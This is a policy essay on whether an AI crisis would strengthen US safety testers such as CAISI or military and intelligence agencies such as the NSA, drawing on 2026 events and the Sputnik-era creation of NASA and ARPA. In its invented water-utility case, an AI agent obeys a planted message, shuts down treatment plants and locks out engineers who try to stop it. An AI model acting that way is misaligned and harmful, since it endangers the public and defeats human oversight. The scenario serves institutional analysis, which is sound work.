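# Whether an AI shock would empower safety institutions or accelerate militarized AI development

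## The question, the rival agencies and what counts as winning

After a crisis, governments hand out money, staff and legal powers much faster than in ordinary years, and some agencies gain far more than others. The question is whether a crisis over artificial intelligence would follow that pattern, and which of two kinds of agency would gain more. A capability agency's main job is to build, buy or use AI for defence or intelligence, while a restraint agency's is to test, limit or regulate a technology. Restraint agencies include safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, although these usually have no power to block a model. If a serious AI event frightened a government into acting, the safety institutes and regulators might grow, or the event might mostly speed up militarized AI development, meaning AI work that defence and intelligence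 agencies pay for, direct or classify for military or intelligence advantage.

The United States went through a small version of this in the spring of 2026. Anthropic, an American AI company, had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and devising ways to exploit them, and officials feared what hackers might do with it. The government already had an office for testing such models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. But the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June gave the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who determines which systems are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. About a week later, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, according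 to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing privately. Some officials complained that the order created a new group to do work CAISI already did, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pressed the administration to preserve the office.

An AI shock is a sudden, widely noticed event involving AI that makes a government act outside its normal routine. Mythos qualifies, even though no disaster occurred, because an administration committed to a hands-off policy turned to its security agencies within a couple of months. An alarming incident that a government ignores is not a shock under this definition. A list of shocks therefore leaves out such incidents, and anyone who reasons from it will tend to overestimate how much governments do.

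### The contenders in Washington

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the largest of the capability agencies. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supports the Maven Smart System, software that pulls battlefield data together for commanders. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies for risky long-range research and runs no laboratories of its own. The Pentagon has no general power to regulate AI companies, but it is a very large customer and can use that leverage harshly. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department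 labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a category that also includes the Chinese firm Huawei. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reported that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the label, while an appeals court in Washington let the blacklist stand.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department. It intercepts foreign communications and takes part in cyberattacks on foreign adversaries. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, as the nominee for the post described in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). The June order gave the agency a new kind of power over AI developers. In a post on X quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads a think tank called the Abundance Institute, warned that a developer cannot opt out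 of the label, which rests on a benchmark it "can't see or contest". The developer can only decline the next step, handing over the model, though the NSA cannot forbid its release.

The Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design and maintain nuclear warheads and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. They have no general authority over AI models, but they have the secure buildings, scientists with security clearances and computing power that a testing programme needs.

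The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. It can issue binding operational directives, which those agencies must follow but private companies need not. On 10 June 2026 it issued a directive on fixing software flaws faster, which Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* judged the clearest enforceable civilian measure to follow the order.

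The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law. It can investigate a company for unfair or deceptive practices, sue it and enforce a settlement for years. It has no power to approve an AI model before release, so it mostly acts once a product is on the market. Its interest in AI safety is recent. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report drawing on Bloomberg, says the commission took steps toward legal action over the safety of the leading AI companies' products days after those companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026.

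That leaves CAISI, the nearest thing the United States has to a safety institute. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Biden, inside the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and with it the loss of the word "safety", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* recorded. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence", an order that Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quoted at length. By 12 October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a separate group of outside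 partners, also dropped "safety" from its name, in late May 2026, as The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reported.)

The renamings changed less than the names suggest. The six tasks the Commerce Department gave the office in June 2025 appear nearly word for word on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, with "SI" replacing "AI". The office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. It cannot compel a company to do anything, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it either.

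### Two poles

Several of these bodies both judge how dangerous a model is and want to use it, and the NSA is the clearest example. In April 2026, *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, reported that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview while its parent department was blacklisting Anthropic, though Reuters could not verify this itself. The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this.

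Critics of the June order object to this double role. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that an intelligence agency applies secret criteria with no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. She accepts that the criteria are secret because a published benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the narrower complaint that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and leave the final decision with the government.

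Restraint agencies also have tasks that promote American AI or its use. CAISI's six tasks include guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and securing US dominance of international standards. Under the June order, CISA is to help rural hospitals and community banks obtain covered frontier models for their own defence. Capability and restraint are therefore better understood as two poles, with each agency somewhere between them and its position open to change.

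A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the job. The bill would be the strongest restraint on AI in federal law, but it would give that power to a capability agency. Whether restraint had won would depend on what the NSA did with a model it wanted to use but also had reason to hold back.

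### How Washington grants money and authority

A US agency needs both authorization and appropriation from Congress, usually in separate laws. Authorization is a statute that lets an agency or programme exist, sets its duties and powers, and often caps its funding. Appropriation provides the money, normally through a yearly vote. A bill that authorizes a large sum for AI testing provides no money until the appropriations committees agree. CAISI has received yearly appropriations, but as of July 2026 no statute set out its responsibilities, according to Transformer. A Commerce Secretary could therefore rename it by announcement, and a hostile one could wind it down almost as easily.

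In a crisis Congress can also pass an emergency supplemental, a bill that provides extra money outside the yearly budget. Lawmakers write these bills in a hurry, which ought to favour agencies with programmes already running, since they can say at once what they would spend the money on.

Congress often creates new legal powers through a must-pass bill, which it is expected to pass every year and to which members attach measures that might never get a vote alone. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, passed every year since the early 1960s. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes members of both parties trying to add limits on selling AI chips to China to the act that month. The act mostly authorizes activities, and the money for them comes from appropriations bills. Some powers carry a sunset clause, which ends them on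 a set date unless Congress renews them.

An executive order is quicker than any of these but weaker. It lets a president tell agencies how to use the money and powers they already have, and a successor can quickly cancel it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, though the institute it had prompted survived. Trump's own June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shows these limits. Agencies are to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the White House budget office is to look for existing grant programmes with money to spare for AI that detects software flaws. Under the order's own terms, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence. The order could, however, change who decides. The NSA director rules on covered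 models in consultation with the head of CISA and two White House officials, among others. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is consulted on the system's design but is not listed among the officials the director must consult on that ruling, and the order never mentions CAISI.

### Five things an agency can win

An agency can gain money, staff, legal authority, better access to models, or a role in decisions from a shock. Different people grant these things and can take them away.

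| Gain | Who grants it | How an agency loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress, by appropriation | Congress votes less the next year |
| Staff | The agency, by hiring; sometimes a company, by lending engineers | Dismissals, resignations, transfers |
| Legal authority | Congress, by statute; the president, by assigning powers the government already has | Repeal, a sunset clause, a new order |
| Access to models | Developers, by agreement, unless a law compels them | A developer withdraws, or the White House limits use |
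| A seat where decisions are made | The president and his staff | The president prefers someone else |

An agency can have access without authority, as CAISI did. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models the public had never seen, and that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Yet CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence when the administration decided that spring and summer what to do about the most powerful models. More money would not necessarily have helped. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a modest increase in CAISI's funding would let it do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

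The NSA had the opposite problem. About three weeks after the June order put its director in charge of classifying models, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, because of limits imposed by the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In August the agency's deputy director told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

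Closeness to the president is the hardest gain to value. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move might give the testers more influence, but it would also take the three out of an office that already had no permanent head. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that some thought the closer tie could bring prominence and perhaps funding, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the industry. On 4 October Trump named four people to lead the Super Intelligence Force, his new task force on AI, none of them from CAISSI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence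 Force* listed them as the Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the FTC chairman, who is the only one of the four running a restraint agency.

Of the five, authority written into a statute probably takes the longest to gain and to lose, while a seat or access to a model can be lost in a week. An agency that seems to have won a month after a shock may therefore not seem so five years later.

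### Four outcomes, and the trouble with counting

An AI shock could empower safety institutes, accelerate military AI, do both or do neither. Capability agencies may gain while restraint agencies stand still or shrink, which is roughly how June 2026 looked from inside CAISI. Restraint agencies may gain alone. Both may gain, since Congress can add money in an emergency without taking it from anyone. Or neither may gain, because a government can respond to a shock by asking companies to behave better. The September 2026 accord, in which Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", would have been an example of this last outcome had he stopped there.

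When safety institutions and military programmes both gain, the size of the gains matters, and percentage growth can mislead. Suppose a testing office has $10 million a year and a defence programme has $10 billion. After a shock, Congress gives the office ten times its old budget and the programme 2 per cent more, so the office has $100 million and the programme $10.2 billion. The office's share of the combined total rises from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the gap between the two budgets widens from $9.99 billion to $10.1 billion. If the office's budget had doubled while the programme's tripled, the office's share would have fallen.

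Budget share shows which way a government is leaning, but not whether the smaller agency can do its work. A testing office doesn't need parity with the Pentagon, but it does need enough people and computing power to examine each important model before release, and someone with the authority to act on what they find. Even an office with a rising share could fall short if the number of models, or the difficulty of testing them, grew faster than its budget.

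## How the definition of an event decides which agency answers it

Which agency gains from a crisis depends partly on what officials decide has happened. A government can treat the same system failure as an attack, a crime or an accident, and it has different agencies for each. Four steps lead from the event to funding for an agency. First, people notice the event. Second, agencies, companies, journalists and politicians offer rival accounts of it. Third, one account prevails, often while investigators are still collecting facts. Fourth, that account suggests which agency should handle the event and which legal tool it can use. Political scientists have theories about each step, and some of those theories cast doubt on whether the steps happen in this order.

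### Which events get a response

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, adds that the public and officials learn of it at almost the same moment. Officials therefore have no time to settle on an account before reporters ask for one. If a company reports an AI incident privately to one agency, that agency does have that time.

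Some writers on AI expect a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable incident, to bring regulation. Disasters have a mixed record of doing so. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His model explains the attention a disaster receives by its news coverage, damage, deaths and scope, the number of groups that speak up, and their attitude to existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. He lists sixteen earthquake policy measures, most of them Californian, from laws that followed the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 to two programmes that followed Northridge in 1994. He traces five to the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 and two to the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, so a disaster abroad can apparently lead a legislature to act at home. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that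 changed state policy as much.

Birkland attributes much of the difference to the experts. Seismologists and earthquake engineers formed a large profession that pressed for a national programme, and Congress created one in 1977. The smaller group that studied wind damage did not get one until 2004. When witnesses at congressional earthquake hearings were not discussing a particular disaster, they talked mostly about the national programme. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief payments whether or not they were discussing a particular disaster. But other differences between the hazards would have the same effect. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, which increases the dread, and stronger buildings reduce the damage. Protection against hurricanes often means unpopular limits on where people may build. The comparison therefore cannot isolate what the profession contributed. The table was also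 compiled by tracing laws back to the earthquakes behind them, so it leaves out earthquakes that led to no law.

If the profession does matter, the number of AI testers who have a worked-out programme before an incident may matter more than the size of the incident.

### Rival accounts and waiting solutions

After a disaster, people with something to lose immediately start giving their own accounts of it. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, the city's promoters played down the danger, while scientists founded the Seismological Society of America the same year. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989, people variously blamed an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. The airline ValuJet blamed its contractor for the 1996 crash of one of its planes. Each account points investigators in a different direction, and calling the event an act of God leaves them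 no one to investigate. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often work to expand or contain an issue after such an event.

Some of the competitors already have a remedy and need a problem to attach it to. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, described organizations in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive more or less independently. In their example, a computer can solve a payroll problem that someone has noticed, but it is also a product whose sellers are already looking for problems it could solve. They simulated such an organization with twenty problems, ten decisions and ten decision makers over twenty periods. Each decision maker spends energy on the decision nearest to completion among those he may take part in, and each problem attaches to the decision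 nearest to completion among those it can reach. The organization makes a decision once participants have spent enough energy to cover all the problems attached to it. Under the heaviest load, the problems require all 66 units of energy that the participants have.

A problem in this model can therefore become attached to a decision just because that decision was open when the problem arrived. The model is based on studies of universities and a simulation that only works out what its assumptions imply, so it isn't evidence about Washington. But it suggests checking which bills are close to passage when an incident happens. If an AI incident happened in November, the yearly defence authorization act would be close to passage, while a bill to establish the AI testing centre in law might be months from a vote. Members of Congress who wanted to act quickly would write their amendments for the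 defence bill, whose committees deal mainly with the Pentagon.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts how John Kingdon adapted the model to government in 1984. His framework has three streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop and revise proposals, often for years. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and who holds office. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly. Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, must still join the proposal to the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that in this framework attention can shift dramatically, but policy changes dramatically only when policymakers are willing and able to solve the problem.

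This gives an advantage to agencies with a costed plan on file, even one drafted for another purpose. It also means the four steps can happen in reverse order. An official who has wanted a programme for years may choose the account of an event that justifies it.

### Threats to survival

Presenting an issue as a threat to survival can make exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the leading figures of the Copenhagen School, call this securitization. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, because in each case speaking is itself an act. An official who uses the word "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop the threat. Wæver thinks it is difficult to prevent those in power from using this claim to gain control of an issue.

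Calling something a security threat is not enough, because an audience has to agree. *Security* says little about who that audience is or how to tell whether it has agreed. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, therefore separates moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair, for example, obtained Parliament's vote for the 2003 invasion of Iraq without persuading the British public. After an AI shock in the United States, the audience would depend on what an agency stood to gain. A president can assign existing powers once his own staff are persuaded, but new money needs a vote in Congress.

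One proposal in securitization theory is to treat a change in policy as the sign that an audience has accepted the threat. Acceptance then cannot explain the change, because the same observation is used for both. The literature also concentrates on successful cases, so it provides less evidence about officials who raised the alarm and got nothing.

Wæver doubted that treating environmental damage as a security problem would always improve matters, because the word "security" still evokes defence and gives the state a leading role. But Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, point out that fear of nuclear catastrophe built support for arms control, and they want fear of autonomous weapons to do the same. Appeals to survival can therefore justify building a technology or restricting it, but they tend to favour agencies that can claim secret knowledge of the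 threat. In the United States, most of those are capability agencies.

### An invented case: the water utility

Suppose a regional utility that supplies water to 700,000 people uses an AI agent, software that plans and carries out tasks on its own, to schedule work on its pumps. One night the agent shuts down all three treatment plants. The taps stay dry for two days, and hospitals move patients elsewhere. By the first morning, investigators know that the agent had read a planted message that came through a foreign server. Someone has sent a ransom demand, which may be a hoax. The agent locked out the engineers who tried to stop it, although the message didn't tell it to. The company that supplied the agent had switched off a rule requiring a person to approve any shutdown. Each of these facts supports a different account of what happened.

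If the White House stresses the foreign server, the event is treated as a foreign attack, and the NSA and Cyber Command take the lead. The defence authorization act for 2019 already lets the president direct Cyber Command to act in foreign networks against a continuing campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Officials would have to link the server to one of these countries, and the intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence they would need. The money would probably go to intelligence collection, hacking tools and AI that finds and exploits software flaws, and much of the spending would be classified. An emergency supplemental could pay for all of it at once.

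The ransom demand makes the event a crime, which the FBI and federal prosecutors would handle. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who intentionally damage computers without authorization. Its weakness is that it requires a human culprit. If the extortionist wanted a small disruption and the AI agent caused a large one, prosecutors would have to argue about how much of the damage he intended. Funding would go to cyber agents, forensic laboratories and lawyers, and would probably be small compared with a supplemental defence appropriation.

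The locked-out engineers suggest a loss of control, meaning that the system did harm nobody had asked for and resisted attempts to stop it. The obvious agency to respond is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which could try to reproduce the behaviour but could not compel the developer to cooperate or make repairs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a system that might provide these powers. Developers would write a safety argument for each advanced system before public release, and they would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of any event that weakened a claim in it. The agency could then contain the harm, examine the system and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. Ortega bases the design on existing rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Without such a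 law, Congress would probably fund testers, computing time and research into containing AI agents, but companies could ignore the resulting advice.

The disabled approval rule makes the shutdown a case of negligence. The FTC could sue the supplier for deception if, for instance, it had advertised human approval as a safeguard. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates drinking water, could ask whether the utility had done the risk assessment that federal law requires of water systems serving more than 3,300 people. Customers could sue both companies. Under this account, restraint agencies could use their strongest existing powers but would get very little new money, since the companies would pay most of the cost.

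So the first account probably brings the largest and fastest funding, while the account that best suits a safety institute comes with no legal tool. Ortega's definition of an incident would fix part of this problem, because the developer would have to report the shutdown before anyone had decided whether a foreign state, a criminal or the agent itself was to blame. The accounts can also be combined, as they were after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. The United States responded by creating both a new military agency and a new civilian one.

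### Does the account come first?

All this assumes that the account selects the agency, but the agencies supply many of the facts from which officials build the account. In the water case, the NSA would report on foreign traffic because that is what it collects, and Cyber Command would have options ready by the afternoon. An office without access to the agent's records could only request them. Several scholars in securitization studies think this is the usual pattern. *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses the work of Didier Bigo, who argues that police, border and intelligence officers brought migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under the single heading of security through their daily work. They drew authority from the belief that they knew the threats best. Jef Huysmans adds that databases and computer networks often shape how politicians see a problem before they start to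 debate it. On this view, the strong agency would have got the water case whatever had happened, and the account would only explain the choice.

Dates would help show whether the account of an event determined which agency led the response. If the White House named a lead agency before it had settled on an account, the account cannot have caused the choice. The reverse order proves less, because the agency may have written the account that led to its selection. A researcher would therefore also need to know who drafted the first briefings.

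A better test arises when investigators overturn the first account of an event. For example, they might establish after three weeks that the foreign server was rented and that no state was involved. If the account determines which agency leads, the lead should pass from Cyber Command to the FTC or the Commerce Department's testing centre. If the agency's strength determines it, Cyber Command should keep the lead and officials should find a new reason, such as the risk that a foreign state will exploit the same weakness. Researchers would have to look at which agency leads and ignore money Congress had already approved, since budgets seldom return to their earlier level after a crisis, whatever prompted the increase.

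Comparing pairs of similar incidents would also help. If officials blamed one shutdown on a foreign state and another on a careless company, and the NSA led the response to both, the account made little difference to which agency led. Cases where a powerful agency pushed its own account and lost would be as informative, because the loss would be hard to explain by the agency's strength alone.

The government's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 suggests that the definition of an event only partly decides which agency answers it. Officials described the danger as hacking, which ruled out most of the government. But CAISI was also testing models for hacking ability, so the description fit CAISI and the NSA about equally. Something else must have decided between them, perhaps the NSA's classified knowledge of attack methods or its existing use of the model.

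## Sputnik: one shock, a military agency and a civilian one

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Within twelve months the United States had responded by opening two new agencies. The Defense Department got the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, while the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) took over space exploration under civilian control. It is not obvious why a civilian agency won this role, since the armed services had most of the rockets, engineers and plans. It is also unclear what kind of victory this was, because NASA was founded to catch up with the Soviet Union, not to slow anything down.

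### An alarmed Congress and a calm president

The rocket that launched Sputnik was an intercontinental missile that could have carried a warhead. In early November the Soviets launched a second, much heavier satellite, and on 6 December the first American attempt, the Navy's Vanguard, failed. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who became Eisenhower's first special assistant for science in November, remembered a "climate of near hysteria" (quoted in Finan, 2023, *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA*). But the political analyst Samuel Lubell, who studied public opinion at the time, found no panic among ordinary Americans. If he was right, the alarm was mainly among politicians, officials and journalists, the people an agency needed to persuade anyway.

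Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not worry him. He regarded it as a scientific achievement that did not change the military balance. U-2 spy planes had shown him that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, but the flights were secret, so he could not cite them as evidence.

A plan for a military build-up was ready almost at once because Eisenhower had commissioned the study behind it before Sputnik. In the spring of 1957 he asked a committee of outside experts, first led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, to study how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. The committee widened its brief to the whole of nuclear defence and reported on 7 November. It recommended roughly $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters, when the country was spending about $47 billion a year on defence. Its conclusions reached the newspapers in December.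 Eisenhower rejected the shelters and most of the other proposals but sped up the missile programmes. Defence spending in 1960 was about $48 billion, hardly more than in 1958. The historian Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), thought that Eisenhower had judged the danger correctly but failed to convince the public of this.

The committee therefore did not get the big defence increase it wanted in the 1950s, despite a plan on file, a frightened Congress and a leak to the press, because the president had decided what Sputnik meant and did not change his mind.

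### A military agency in four months

Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy founded ARPA by departmental directive on 7 February 1958. Its first work was on space technology, ballistic missile defence and solid rocket fuels, according to DARPA's *ARPA is born*. McElroy could move quickly because he was reorganizing projects that his own department already controlled.

Congress backed him that winter in a supplemental military construction bill. The bill allowed the Secretary of Defense to run any space project the president chose, but only for one year. His authority over missiles and weapons-related space projects was permanent. Anyone who wanted to move other space projects out of the Pentagon therefore had a one-year deadline.

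While the argument continued, ARPA paid for a large new rocket that Wernher von Braun's engineers were designing for the Army, and it began TIROS, the first weather satellite. A 1975 study by Richard J. Barber Associates, quoted in SpaceNews, found that virtually all of NASA's programme of the 1960s was "on paper in ARPA" by the summer and autumn of 1958. Under the garbage-can model, ARPA would have the advantage because it had the solutions, the staff and a few months' start, but it lost most of the civil programme.

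### Who decided, and when

Several other bodies also wanted control of the space programme. Senators introduced bills to give it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, or to a new Department of Science and Technology. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had rocket or satellite projects. Defense officials argued that their department already employed the scientists and owned the test sites, and that dividing the work between agencies would waste time in a race with the Soviet Union.

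Killian at first gave this argument a good deal of weight. In *Memorandum on Organizational Alternatives for Space Research and Development* (1957), he thought it "entirely feasible" for the Defense Department to sponsor both military and non-military space research. But he also explained that many scientists objected because military control might confine the research to narrow military aims and would give the rest of the world the impression that the United States had no other purpose in space. One of his alternatives was to give more money to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body that had done research on flight since 1915.

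Accounts differ on when Eisenhower decided to create a civilian space agency. Finan writes that by mid-December Killian had recommended one and Eisenhower had privately agreed. That is hard to reconcile with the minutes of a meeting with Republican leaders on 4 February, which Kraemer reprints in *Organizing for Exploration*. Eisenhower said that priority seemed to rest with Defense, which had all the hardware, and that it might carry out non-military projects on the orders of a civilian scientific group. He said he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, than hit the moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". Vice President Nixon and Killian argued for the peaceful side of the programme, and Nixon wanted a separate agency for it. It seems more likely that Eisenhower was still open to persuasion than that he was hiding a decision from the congressmen. He approved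 a civilian agency on 5 March.

In *Organization for Civil Space Programs*, Killian, Brundage and Rockefeller (1958) recommended rebuilding NACA as the new civilian space agency, and Eisenhower approved. Percival Brundage ran the Bureau of the Budget, and Nelson Rockefeller chaired the president's committee on government organization. NACA had about 7,500 employees, including roughly 2,000 scientists and engineers, and laboratories worth $300 million. It had worked on rocket engines and high-altitude flight, and it got on well with the armed services. The three men admitted that NACA had little experience with large development contracts and that most rocket experts worked for the Pentagon or its contractors.

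They argued against the Defense Department mostly because it was military "in law and in the eyes of the world", already had too much to do, and might neglect work that had no military use. Other countries would also find it harder to cooperate. These arguments rested on a judgement that space had "relatively limited military significance, at least for the foreseeable future". If the three men had thought that sending probes to the moon would decide a war, their other reasons would probably have counted for much less.

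### How the civilians kept what they had won

The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget and management office, wrote the bill with help from Killian's staff and NACA. Nobody from the Defense Department sat in the drafting group. The White House wanted a bill within a month and expected the services to argue among themselves and then demand drastic changes. NACA's leaders wanted a board to direct the agency, as theirs always had, but the Bureau insisted on a single head whom the president would appoint and could hold responsible. Finan, whose father ran the drafting, may be partial in giving the Bureau much of the credit for NASA's later strength, but he may well be right.

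Lyndon Johnson, the Senate's Democratic leader, was an important supporter of the civilian plan in Congress. His subcommittee had held two months of hearings on Sputnik and called for a civilian agency. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958.

The Pentagon had meanwhile tried to negotiate to keep programmes that the coming law would take from it. On 2 April Eisenhower had told Defense and NACA to sort out which space programmes should move, and had instructed that everything should go except work peculiar to weapons or military operations. But by May the two had agreed that Defense would keep projects with no clear military use, including human spaceflight and a rocket engine with a million pounds of thrust. Maurice Stans, the new budget director, told Eisenhower on 13 May that Defense had refused to give up areas that might some day matter to it, and that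 NACA's representatives had felt obliged to take the best terms on offer. Stans asked him to send the two back to consult the budget office and Killian, and Eisenhower's staff acted on the request the same day. NASA later ran both human spaceflight and the engine project.

NACA would have given away part of its mandate to a department hundreds of times its size. The budget office noticed and could go straight to a president who cared about the outcome. Under a less interested president, a civilian agency might have ended up with little more than the weather satellites, even with a good statute.

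### What the Army lost and the military kept

NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with about 8,000 people from NACA. The Navy's 157-person Vanguard team joined that year and became the core of the Goddard Space Flight Center. The Army's contract with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California passed to NASA at the end of the year. The Army kept control of von Braun's group in Huntsville, Alabama, for longer.

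That group moved to NASA after an October 1959 agreement between Thomas Gates, the acting Secretary of Defense, and Keith Glennan, NASA's first administrator. They agreed in *Memorandum From Gates and Glennan to Eisenhower* that there was "no clear military requirement" for very large rockets, though one might arise later, and that civilian exploration definitely needed them. NASA promised to build such rockets for the Pentagon if it ever asked. Rivalry between the services also helped. According to Defense Media Network, McElroy had begun asking why the Army in particular was running a major launch programme. The move to NASA took the project away from the Army without giving it to the Air Force.

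The armed forces kept everything they thought essential. Killian and his colleagues had never proposed taking missiles, missile defence, military communications or reconnaissance satellites from them. In February 1958 Eisenhower had also approved Corona, a secret photographic satellite for the CIA and the Air Force to develop.

A peaceful space programme was useful to the secret one. Kraemer explains that Eisenhower wanted other countries to accept satellites passing overhead, which they would do more readily if the satellites were openly scientific. Reconnaissance satellites could then use the same freedom. She thinks this policy "virtually assured" a civilian agency. The February minutes suggest that it ensured only civilian direction and left open who would build and fly the rockets, but it helps explain why the intelligence agencies had no reason to fight NASA. Concern for foreign opinion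 was partly a way to protect espionage, not only a reason for restraint.

### Growth, share and borrowed staff

Some of NASA's rapid early growth was an accounting change. Glennan wrote in his diary that NACA's budget for fiscal 1959 was $101 million, and that NASA expected to have about $300 million that year after taking over Defense projects and the money Congress had already voted for them. Apart from the $300 million estimate, the figures below come from Kraemer. The staff count for 1960 seems to predate the arrival of the Huntsville group.

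| Year | NACA/NASA budget | Own staff | Contractors' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | about $100 million | 8,040 | not given |
| 1959 | about $300 million | not given | not given |
| 1960 | roughly $500 million | 10,200 | 36,500 |
| 1961 | $964 million | 17,500 | 57,000 |
| 1962 | $1,825 million | 23,700 | 115,500 |

By the end of 1960 NASA had more than 16,000 employees, about twice as many as when it opened two years earlier. Roughly two-thirds of the increase, 5,367 people, had transferred from the Army's missile agency.

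ARPA survived the loss of its founding purpose, but it had to find other work. According to *DARPA*, an anniversary history of the agency, ARPA spent the 1960s on missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and Project AGILE, a classified Vietnam War programme with little oversight.

Funding for science in general also rose. Congress gave the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, about $134 million for 1959, nearly $100 million more than the year before. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science, mathematics and language teaching. Its sponsors probably put "defense" in the title to help it pass.

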